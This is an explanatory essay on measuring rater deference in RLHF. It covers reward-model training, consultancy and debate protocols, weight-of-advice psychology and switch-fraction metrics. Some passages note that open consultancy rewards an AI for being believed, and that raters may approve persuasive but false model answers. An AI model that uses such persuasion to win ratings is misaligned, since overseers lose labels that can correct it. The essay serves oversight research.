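# Measuring how much human feedback is deference to the model being trained

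## When is a human label really the model's own opinion?

Companies that build large language models train and test them partly on human judgments. People called raters read the output of the model being judged (the overseen model) and rate it or choose the better of two responses, and the company uses those labels to decide what the model should do more of. The labels are worth paying for because they should provide a person's own view of whether the output is good, which the overseen model lacks. A label doesn't provide that view when the rater defers, which means adopting the model's view because the model gave it and not because the rater's own check supports it.

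One question in an experiment from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asks for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, a constructed language with very few speakers. The two options differ in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. A version of GPT-4 went through the sentence phrase by phrase, stated that *klaku* means cry and *krixa* means scream, and picked the option with *klaku*. Suppose a company shows this answer to a rater who knows no Lojban and has ten minutes. The breakdown is orderly and sounds competent, so the rater marks it correct, and training rewards the model for it. The answer may well be right, but this rater would have accepted it just as readily if the model had swapped the two meanings.

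Raters do get questions they cannot check. In December 2024 Google reportedly told GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff evaluate its Gemini models, that raters should stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and instead rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest (Engadget, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*). A later Guardian investigation, reposted in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a rater who had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics with "no knowledge" of either. Another rater's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of roughly 500 words each fell from 30 minutes to 15. Google told both outlets that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its algorithms. The reports are therefore evidence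 about raters' working conditions, but the reward step in the Lojban example remains a supposition.

### How a rating becomes a reward

The standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each prompt, and raters rank them or pick the better of two. Next, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that using the reward model in place of people for the rest of training keeps the reward tied to human preferences while requiring less human input. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the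 fine-tuned model.

The reward model's training objective makes the problem easy to see. Write x for the prompt, y for the response the rater preferred and y′ for the one the rater rejected. The reward model r assigns each response a number, and in the usual form training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. What enters the formula is a prompt, two responses and a winner. The rater's reason for the choice does not enter it at all. A choice that took twenty minutes in a dictionary and a choice that rested on the response's confident tone move the reward model in the same direction by the same amount.

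Some developers skip the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons in one stage. This method also relies entirely on the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that, in production, developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts. Raters in a later round may therefore be judging a model that has already learned from their earlier choices.

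Human labels are no longer the only source of reward. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a shift towards AI-generated feedback and, in mathematics and code, towards rewards that a program can verify. People still provide some of the feedback. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks that crowd workers do to improve its models. If automatic checks take over the checkable tasks, raters will probably see more of the outputs that are hard for anyone to verify, where they are most tempted to defer to the model.

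### Protocols that help the rater

Researchers have proposed several ways to help people judge outputs that exceed their own knowledge. Those described below all give the rater more AI-written text to read.

In critique-assisted evaluation, an AI assistant writes comments on the flaws in an output, and the rater reads them before judging. The assistant may be the model being overseen, a copy of it or a different model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "rater assistance", which also covers an AI that takes over parts of the rating task.

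Consultancy is a protocol in which one AI argues to the rater for one answer. Recchia and colleagues recount how earlier experiments assigned the AI its side, so that it argued for the correct answer half of the time and a rater who always agreed would score 50%. In open consultancy the AI chooses which answer to defend, so a rater who always agrees scores whatever the AI scores, e.g. 75% if the AI is right on three questions out of four. That score is the simple deference baseline, and it is much harder to beat than 50%. The term "open consultancy" comes from a 2024 proposal by Roger, which also included a training step in which the AI's reward is the probability the rater gives that its chosen answer is correct, so the AI is rewarded for being believed.

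In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and the rater decides which is right. Each copy has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, which is missing when a single model advises the rater. Debate works only if raters tend to find true arguments more persuasive than false ones.

### How the model's view reaches the label

The most direct way for a model's opinion to influence a human label is through the output being rated. Raters have to read an answer to rate it, and an answer to a factual question already states the model's view of what is right. Automation bias is people's tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. A rater with this bias can defer to the model without seeing a critique or debate.

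Critiques and suggested ratings can add a further verdict, and how much they add depends on what the assistant shows the rater. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, writes out its reasoning, and gives a label with a confidence score. Raters who see only the search results and quotations still have to judge the evidence themselves, but those who also see the label and score can simply copy them. In the experiments, this fuller display led to over-reliance, meaning that raters followed the AI where it was wrong and did worse than without it. If the assistant is a copy of the overseen model, it may well also share the mistakes it is meant to find.

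A debate gives the rater arguments on both sides, so there is no single verdict to copy. This protects less against deference if the rater can tell which side the model would take when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone who starts with no leaning and does not know which side the model being overseen favours. They doubt that such a judge will always be available in real evaluations.

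A rater can also ask a chatbot privately. There is direct evidence on how often people do this in online studies, though not in labelling work for AI companies specifically. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) linked the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits study participants. Participants used ChatGPT's help in 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About half of those, or roughly 0.5% of all submissions, included choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats closest to a preference label.

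This is far below the estimate by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model on one text-summarising task. The two results are compatible, because summarising is a task that invites a chatbot and most studies on Prolific are not. For rating work the low average is only partly reassuring:

- The help was concentrated. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a small pool of raters with one or two heavy users could look quite different from the average.
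- Longer and better-paid tasks had higher odds of assistance. Expert rating of long answers is probably both.
- Nothing much happened to people who did it. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions with a payment decision where the instructions had explicitly banned AI, and the researchers running those studies had paid for all 60.
- The histories cover ChatGPT only, and about three quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month.

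Finally, a rater may guess the model's verdict without seeing it. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy, in which the rater knows what the model has claimed, or has a belief about what it would claim, and leans that way before any oversight protocol begins. Their example is a person who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human intentions. The model has been right about most other things, and the person's employer would probably like the answer to be yes. This kind of deference is hard to deal with because a company can log which critiques a rater opened but not what the rater guessed.

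### Deference, persuasion and agreement

Seeing the model's view does not by itself spoil a label. Suppose three raters all mark the model's answer to the Lojban question correct. One knows no Lojban and trusts the model. Another also knows no Lojban, but reads the breakdown, looks up *klaku* and *krixa* in a dictionary and confirms the definitions. The third is fluent and had settled on the same answer before reading the model's. All three labels look the same in the training data, even though the first rater deferred to the model, the second was persuaded by good reasons, and the third agreed with the model because both were right.

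The raters differ in what they would have done if the model had been wrong. The fluent rater and the rater who looked the words up would have rejected the answer, but the deferring rater would still have accepted it. A label is evidence of whether an answer is right only if the rater is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones, and a rater who always defers is equally likely to accept either.

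Suppose, as an illustration, that the model is right on 75 answers out of 100. If a rater accepts everything, an accepted answer has a 75% chance of being right, the same as with no rating at all. If a rater checks the answers, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, then 87% of the accepted answers are right and two thirds of the rejected ones are wrong. If the same rater gets tired and defers on a random half of the items, about 80% of the accepted answers are right, and the share of wrong answers the rater catches falls from 60% to 30%.

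Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, reach a similar result formally for workers who copy labels from a language model. A worker can report either a conclusion from careful thought or a low-effort label from a chatbot. The person who commissioned the work has also collected some chatbot labels for the same questions. The score measures how far a worker's answers agree with other workers' answers beyond what those collected labels already predict. A worker who only copies chatbot labels gets a score close to zero on average, provided that the collected labels account for most of what the copied labels have in common.

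If the model knows more than the rater, deferring to it will produce more accurate labels than the rater could produce alone. But these labels can't correct the model, because they contain nothing that its own answers didn't, and raters end up approving its mistakes. Deference is arguably worse for matters of taste. When a company asks people which response they prefer, it wants to learn their preferences, and answers copied from the model can't substitute for those, even if the model is very capable.

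Labels are difficult to classify when the model has persuaded the rater. Raters can't always check an argument independently, and a rater may weigh one carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is sound or just clever. If false arguments persuade this rater as often as true ones, the label carries no more information than a deferential one, however much thought went into it. Persuasion therefore preserves information only to the extent that good reasons persuade raters more than bad ones do, an assumption that debate also relies on.

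Most real raters check some claims and take others on trust, in proportions that presumably depend on the difficulty of the task and the time allowed. One open question is how to measure the share of labels that are deferential, when these look identical to the rest. Psychologists use a standard measure called the weight of advice for how far people move towards advice, but no published figure seems to exist for raters in a production training pipeline, so applying the laboratory results to them is an inference. Another question is how large the deferential share can get before it harms training, which should depend a good deal on whether raters defer on random items or mainly on the ones where the model is wrong.

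## How do psychologists measure how far people follow advice?

Psychologists measure advice-taking by asking a person for the same judgment twice, before and after the person sees someone else's. How far the second answer moves towards the advice shows how much weight the person gave it. Most of this research uses numerical estimates such as dates, distances and prices, and the advice usually comes from another person. The experiments define exactly what following advice means, and give some idea of how far it is sensible to follow it.

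### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The participant is the "judge", who has to give the answer, and the "advisor" only supplies an opinion. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, put 30 undergraduates through the following steps:

1. The student estimates the dates of 15 historical events. For example, the student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905.
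2. The computer shows each question again, with the student's first answer and the estimate of an advisor. "Advisor K" thinks the canal opened in 1830. The computer draws this advice at random from 50 estimates that other students gave earlier.
3. The student gives a final answer, and is free to use the advice or ignore it.

The students got no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate with a below-average error, so they had a reason to take good advice seriously.

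The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone scores an answer 6 out of 10, learns that an adviser scored it 9, and changes their score to 7. The weight of advice is (7 − 6) / (9 − 6) ≈ 0.33. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

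In Yaniv's experiment the average weight was 0.27, which would move the student in the Suez example from 1905 to about 1885. Going halfway would have given 1867 or 1868, close to the actual opening in 1869. The advisors were no worse than the students (their average error was about 50 years, against 56 for the students' first answers), but 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than half of the weight.

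Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. The students gave the advice less weight than that but lost little accuracy as a result. Their limited use of the advice cut their average error from 56 to 45 years, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3–6%.

### Why people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this pattern egocentric discounting, meaning that people give their own first opinion more weight than equally good advice. They attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's reasons for a different one. In Yaniv's later results, the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. This fits the explanation, since people who know more can presumably think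 of more reasons for their own answer. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that people have a rough sense of how good their answers are.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested the explanation by deceiving their participants. People estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each question again with their own answer and another participant's. On one or two questions, the researchers presented the person's real answer as the advice and a different number as the person's own answer. People who relied on their original reasons should have moved most of the way to the "advice", because those reasons supported it. But those who didn't notice the swap moved only 39% of the way in the first experiment and 22% to 29% in the next three, mostly sticking with the number they believed was theirs. Asking them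 to hurry made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that they were inventing new reasons for the false answer.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that people discount advice out of a default caution that evolved because other people's interests rarely match one's own, and an advisor might mislead. Their experiments show that access to reasons can't fully explain the discounting. The experiments are weaker evidence for caution, because none of them varied how much reason participants had to distrust the advisor.

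Jaquiery did vary this in the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*. Participants got advice on dates from two advisors that generated it in exactly the same way. Jaquiery told them that one advisor would always give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it less weight if it came from the second advisor (0.48, compared with 0.67 for the first). These figures are rough because only 15 people contributed to the comparison, but an earlier run of the same design gave the same result.

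Suspicion of motives probably doesn't fully explain why people discount advice either. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had people judge the direction of moving dots with the help of seven artificial advisers, which the researchers avoided describing as having intentions. People still overweighted their own judgments, even when told how accurate they and the adviser were, and they lost the most potential accuracy when the adviser was good. The hypothesis is hard to rule out, though, because an evolved habit of caution might persist where there is nobody to distrust. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found that confidence in the first estimate and trust in the advice together predicted how much people discounted it, so several causes may well operate at once.

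Some of these explanations apply less to raters. A model's answer or critique usually comes with reasons, whereas advisors in these experiments mostly give only a number. If missing reasons are part of why people discount advice, raters should discount a model's view less. Trouche and colleagues also describe work by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in which people who had not yet formed an opinion used other people's opinions in a largely unbiased way. A rater who reads the model's answer before thinking about the question is in much the same position. Egocentric discounting may therefore do little to keep raters from deferring to the model, though this is an extrapolation from laboratory experiments.

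### Average weights across studies

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. The figure depended on how the experimenters had described the advisor:

- 32% for advisors whose description suggested low-quality advice, e.g. novices
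- 37% for neutral descriptions, e.g. "another participant"
- 48% for descriptions that suggested high-quality advice, e.g. experts, or the average of many people's estimates

The gap between the low and neutral groups was too small to count as a real difference. Bailey and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Filling in the studies that seem to be missing would lower the three figures to 29%, 36% and 41%.

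Only the advisor's description independently predicted the overall weight people gave the advice. The advice's actual accuracy did not predict that weight once the analysis controlled for the description. This is worrying if it also holds for raters, because it suggests they will follow a model based on its reputation rather than on whether it is right about the item in front of them.

Individual experiments are a bit more encouraging. In another of Yaniv's studies, a computer generated advice that pointed towards the truth half the time and away from it otherwise. The better-informed participants gave the helpful advice weights of 0.27 to 0.33, depending on its distance from their first answer, and the unhelpful advice weights of 0.18 to 0.29. Nobody had told them which advice was helpful, so they must have been checking it against what they knew. But the difference is small, and they still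 moved a fair distance towards the unhelpful advice.

Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for an automated adviser. After a spell of bad recommendations, people gave its advice less weight than before, even once it was as accurate as it had been at the start. People in both studies could see the adviser's mistakes. Raters often never learn the right answer, so a model's reputation may survive errors that would otherwise damage it.

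How far people follow advice also depends on the type of question. With neutral advisors, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. People may therefore defer most on matters of taste, where copied answers are least useful to a company. However, Bailey and colleagues covered only numerical estimates, and most preference labels are choices between distinct options.

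### How much weight would be best?

Researchers often treat 50% as the rational weight to give advice. This is correct if the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate, but raters and models often won't be. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the forecasting literature, Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 how to weight two forecasts to minimise the variance of the combined error. The same calculation applies to a rater who sees a model's estimate.

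Suppose that the rater and the model are both right on average, so that neither has a systematic bias. The rater's errors have standard deviation s, the model's have standard deviation t, and the correlation between them is r. If the rater gives the model's estimate a weight of w, the final error is (1 − w) times the rater's error plus w times the model's error. Its variance is

(1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst

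Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes the final estimate as accurate as possible:

w* = (s² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

If s and t are equal, w* is 0.5 at any correlation below 1. If the rater's errors are typically twice as large as the model's (s = 2, t = 1), the best weight depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between errors (r) | Best weight on the model (w*) | Standard deviation of the final error |
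|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

When the errors are unrelated, combining the less accurate rater's estimate with the model's still improves on the model's alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the rater's opinion adds nothing, because the rater's estimate then behaves like the model's estimate plus unrelated noise, and mixing in a noisier copy of an estimate can't improve it. In general, this happens when r = t/s, so the more accurate the model is relative to the rater, the lower the correlation at which the rater becomes redundant. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves the corresponding condition for when combining two forecasts improves on both.

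The weight above 1 in the last row means going past the model's answer, away from the rater's own opinion. This makes sense if the rater tends to make the same mistakes as the model, but larger, because the gap between their answers then shows which way the model is wrong. Such weights appear in *Too similar to combine?* as negative weights on one of the forecasts. The paper notes that forecasters usually ignore or trim them, and that estimates of them are very uncertain.

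The formula also shows why a high weight of advice isn't by itself a sign that something has gone wrong. For the rater with s = 2, t = 1 and unrelated errors, a typical laboratory weight of 0.3 would give final errors with a standard deviation of 1.43. Copying the model every time would reduce this to 1.00, and using the best weight, 0.8, would reduce it to 0.89. Copying here produces much more accurate labels than ordinary egocentric discounting, and only slightly less accurate ones than the best weight. But a copied label gives the company no new information, while a label from a rater who moves 80% of the way still partly reflects the rater's own opinion.

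In practice, s, t and r are usually unknown for a given rater and task, and they probably vary from item to item. Zonca and colleagues handled this variation by computing a separate benchmark for each judgment, using the accuracy and stated confidence of both the person and the adviser. That required an experiment with known answers and many trials per person.

### What an average weight hides

An average weight of 0.3 could come from someone who moves about a third of the way towards the advice on each question. Love and colleagues point out that it could equally come from someone who ignores the advice on 70% of questions and adopts it outright on the other 30%. If these were ratings of a model's answers, the first person's ratings would all shift slightly towards the model's opinion. The second person would repeat the model's opinion on almost a third of the items and rate the rest independently.

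There is good evidence that people sometimes choose between their own estimate and the advice, and sometimes average the two. In 2009 Soll and Larrick found that weights cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or below, 22% were 0.7 or above, and 20% were in between.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a statistical model that separates these strategies, called the dual hurdle model. It treats advice-taking as two stages. First the person makes a quick choice to decline the advice (a weight of 0), adopt it (a weight of 1) or compromise. The probabilities are

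- decline: eᵃ / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)
- adopt: eᵇ / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)
- compromise: 1 / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b depend on features of the situation, such as how far the advice is from the first estimate. In the second stage, which occurs only if the person compromises, the person settles on a weight between 0 and 1. The model describes these weights with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose average μ can also depend on the situation. The overall average weight is then

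P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

For example, suppose someone declines the advice 40% of the time, adopts it 10% of the time, and moves 40% of the way toward it the other 50% of the time. Their average is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, the same as the two people above.

Separating the stages can change the interpretation of a result. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment on distances between European capitals, in which people gave little weight to advice close to their first estimate. This effect came from the first stage, where people declined such advice, perhaps because they saw no need to revise an answer that the advisor more or less shared. Egocentric discounting in the same data came mainly from the second stage, where people who compromised stayed too close to their own answer. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* gives another example from a comparison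 of China and Germany, in which the Chinese participants used advice more, mostly because they more strongly preferred to average the two judgments.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of the dual hurdle model so far, with over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common strategy overall, and people fully adopted advice relatively rarely. But strategies varied a lot between studies and between individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The low rate of full adoption is only mildly reassuring about raters, because a rater who has to choose between two responses can't compromise between them.

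### Problems with the formula

The formula for the weight of advice divides by the distance between the advice and the first estimate, which causes problems when that distance is small. If the first estimate and the advice are both 9, the formula divides by zero. Researchers normally drop these cases. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* dropped 2.6% of the age judgments and 1.0% of the trustworthiness judgments for this reason. That loss is tolerable, but raters and models would presumably agree far more often on a coarse rating scale, where dropping those items could remove most of the data. Agreement can also make a person more confident in an answer, and the formula doesn't measure that influence.

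If the advice is close to the first estimate but not identical, the weight becomes unstable. For example, if the first estimate is 6.0 and the advice is 6.1, a final answer of 6.2 gives a weight of 2 and a final answer of 5.9 gives a weight of −1, although the person moving the slider may see no difference between these numbers.

Values outside the range from 0 to 1 can also be genuine. A person may distrust an adviser enough to move the other way, or may overshoot because the advice showed that the first estimate was too low. Researchers have handled such values differently:

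- Trouche and colleagues removed them, which cost about 3% of their cases.
- Love and colleagues followed the common convention of clipping, i.e. they counted negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1, and then compared the results with the unclipped data.
- The face study removed weights beyond ±1.3, then pulled any remaining outliers in to three standard deviations from the mean.
- *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute distances, and counts weights above 1 as 1.

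A drawback of the last approach is that it ignores whether a person moves towards the advice or away from it. If the first estimate is 6 and the advice is 9, a person who moves to 5 gets a weight of 0.33, and so does a person who moves to 7.

Clipping negative weights to 0 can make people seem to follow advice when they don't. Suppose a person ignores the advice, but their second answers vary, so that half of the weights are 0.2 and half are −0.2. The true average is 0, but clipping raises it to 0.1. Bailey and colleagues warn that clipping biases results towards finding advice-taking, although they think the effect is generally minor because most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice.

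Clipping mattered more for Love and colleagues, whose participants judged the mix of blue and orange on a screen and answered with a slider. In their data, 26% of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The clipped data had clear peaks at 0 and 1, as if people often declined or adopted the advice outright, but the peaks disappeared in the raw data. Soll and Larrick's peaks are probably real, since only 4.6% of their weights were out of range. Still, anyone who applies the dual hurdle model to slider ratings should look at the unclipped values first.

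Love and colleagues suggest a measure that avoids the division. For each person, they suggest plotting how far the answer moved (final − initial) against how far away the advice was (advice − initial) and fitting a straight line. The slope serves as the weight of advice. Items where the advice was very close to the initial answer have little influence on the slope, and no values need to be clipped. The method requires many similar items per person. A slope of 0.3 can also come from someone declining the advice on some items and adopting it on others, so the individual points are worth checking too.

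Neither measure shows that the advice caused the change. People who answer a question twice often give different answers even without advice, and the second answer may happen to be closer to the advice, especially if the first was careless. To check for this, Love and colleagues asked for a second answer without giving any recommendation on 20% of the trials.

First estimates can also stop being independent of the advice. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that people who received advice on some questions gave better first estimates on later questions of the same type, particularly if the advice was good. They had learned from the advisor, so the first estimates recorded as their own opinion were partly the result of earlier advice. Something similar could happen to a rater who works with one model for months. The rater's first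 answers would come to resemble the model's and need less revision, and the rater's errors might well become more correlated with the model's, moving towards the point where the rater adds nothing.

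## How can these measures be applied to preference labels and verdicts?

The weight of advice is calculated from three numbers: a first estimate, the advice and a final estimate. A normal rating task records only the final one. Measuring deference in ratings therefore requires choosing what to treat as the advice and the rater's first view, and different choices can give very different results from the same ratings. Most of the measures below come from research on AI-assisted decisions, so applying them to training labels is an inference.

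### What counts as advice, and as the rater's own view

A rater may see several things that could count as advice:

- A suggested rating or label. This is the simplest case, because the AI gives its view on the rater's own scale. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had annotators choose themes for quotes from community conversations, and showed some of them the themes that GPT-4 or Llama had picked.
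- The response itself. Here, disagreeing with the model means marking its answer wrong.
- A critique's conclusion. A critique may list three flaws without giving a rating. A researcher can ask the assistant for a rating that the rater never sees, but it may not match the impression that the critique leaves.
- The response that the model prefers. If one model wrote both responses, neither is "its answer", and someone has to ask it to choose. The choice may depend on how they ask: Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that the order of the options can change a model's labels.

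The recorded advice may also differ from what the rater saw. Before their experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked their model each question directly and recorded its answer. They later looked at 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. Those people look independent in the data, but they may have followed the model.

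The rater's first view is also ambiguous, because it depends on when the researcher asks for it. Suppose a rater thinks a historical claim is 50% likely to be true, raises this to 70% after reading the model's confident answer, and raises it again to 80% after reading a supportive critique. If the advice is treated as 100% certain, the weight is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60 measured from the start, but only (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33 measured from after the rater read the answer. The lower figure includes only the critique's influence, not the answer's. For an essay or a poem, it may be the only figure available, since nobody can rate a text before reading it.

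Most researchers in this area do ask for a first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them had people decide once alone and again after the advice. (Some designs manage without a first answer by comparing raters who saw the AI's view with raters who didn't.)

### Ratings and probabilities

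For numeric ratings, the weight of advice can be used unchanged if the AI gives a number on the same scale. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More than Their Peers*, used it for a task similar to rating. Students estimated what proportion of a news article a human had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT or another person, and could then revise their own. Fu and Hanaki also fitted a two-stage model, similar in concept to the dual hurdle model. Students were more likely to take the advice when it was far from their first estimate, but those who took it moved a smaller share of the way toward it.

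Rating scales are often much coarser than a percentage. If a rater gives a response 3 out of 5 and the AI gives it 4, the rater can't move a third of the way, so the weight of advice has to be a whole number, usually 0 or 1. On a short scale, it mostly measures whether the rater switched.

Other studies ask people how likely it is that the model's answer is right. The formula then needs a probability for the advice, and a model that just answers "B" hasn't supplied one. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people's average belief in the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81 after they consulted a chatbot. There are two obvious ways to turn this into a weight:

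- If the advice counts as certainty, the weight is (0.81 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.60.
- If the advice counts as 75% confidence, because the model was right on 75% of the questions, the weight is (0.81 − 0.53) / (0.75 − 0.53) = 1.27.

With the first coding, people seem to have discounted the advice, though less than they usually do in the laboratory. With the second, they seem to have gone well past it. Nothing about their behaviour differs between the two figures. (Both also divide one average by another, which isn't the same as averaging each person's own weight.)

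Coding the advice as certainty at least keeps most weights between 0 and 1. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) did this with 118 students, who answered multiple-choice questions, saw GPT-3.5's answers and then updated the probability they gave to each option. Zhang set negative weights, about 6% of the total, to zero. The average weight was 0.37, and the weight that would have given the most accurate probabilities was 0.61. The best weight is below 1 because, under this coding, a weight of 1 means treating the AI as infallible. Someone who initially gives the model's answer a probability of 0.53, knows that the model is right 75% of the time and moves to exactly 0.75 gets a weight of only 0.47.

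The 75% coding is fairer to this person, but it gives misleading weights for people who start out more confident than the advice. A rater who goes from 0.80 to 0.90 after learning that the model agrees gets a weight of 0.10 / −0.05 = −2, as if the model's agreement had made them less confident.

The ambiguity goes away if the AI states its confidence on the rater's scale. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) had people answer with a slider that ran from "definitely" one label to "definitely" the other, and the advice was a position on the same slider. The researchers allowed weights of up to 5 for people who went past the advice, because someone who already leans the same way as the AI can reasonably end up more confident than either was alone. They ignored movements smaller than the width of the slider's knob.

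Another option is to measure the shift in log-odds, without dividing by anything. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the shift is the final value minus the initial one. Going from 0.53 to 0.81 is a shift of 1.33, which is how Recchia and colleagues reported the result. This measure needs no assumption about how confident the advice was, and it has a natural benchmark. If a model is right 75% of the time whichever answer is correct, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the rater knows, then learning its answer should add ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, which would take a rater from 0.53 to 0.77. The actual shift was slightly larger, but people had also talked to a chatbot about the question, so they had more information than the answer alone.

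Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so Recchia and colleagues counted anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%. A rater who goes from 50% to complete certainty then shifts by 4.6, but would shift by 6.9 if the limits were 0.1% and 99.9%. If many raters push the slider to the end, the average depends a good deal on an arbitrary choice of limits.

### Verdicts and pairwise choices

When the rater can only say "right" or "wrong", or pick one of two responses, there is no distance to measure. The usual substitute is the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as

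switch fraction = decisions switched to match the AI / decisions on which person and AI first disagreed

Raees and Papangelis describe it more loosely, as the percentage of decisions people change after seeing the advice. The denominator a study uses is worth checking, because dividing by all decisions can give a far smaller number.

The rest of this section uses one example. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 80 right. A rater marks each answer as right or wrong, reads the model's defence of it, and may then change the mark. At first the rater marks 30 answers as wrong, of which 18 are right and 12 are wrong. After reading the defences, the rater accepts 12 of the 18 right answers and 6 of the 12 wrong ones. The rater keeps the other 70 marks, which already agreed with the model.

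| Rater's first mark | Model's answer | Items | Finally accepted | Finally marked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with model | Right | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Agrees with model | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Disagrees with model | Right | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Disagrees with model | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 88 | 80 |

The rater switched on 18 of the 30 disagreements, so the switch fraction is 0.60. Over all 100 decisions it would be 0.18.

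The calculation is the same for pairwise preferences, except that the AI's preferred response takes the place of its answer. Some preference scales also record how much better the chosen response is. A researcher could number such a scale from, say, −3 to 3 and compute a weight of advice, although the coarse-scale problem would apply here too.

Collapsing a longer scale into two verdicts can hide changes in raters' answers. Jain and colleagues let raters mark a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source, then counted everything except "accurate" as inaccurate. This makes sense for scoring accuracy, but a rater who moves from "unsupported" to "inaccurate" because the AI said so wouldn't count as having switched.

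The switch fraction also treats a rater who was guessing the same as one who was sure. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, instead estimate the probability that a particular person accepts contradicting advice, given the person's confidence in the first decision and the AI's stated confidence. This would be useful for raters because giving way on a confident judgment, unlike giving way on a guess, may lose a lot of information. But it requires raters to report their confidence on every item.

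### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

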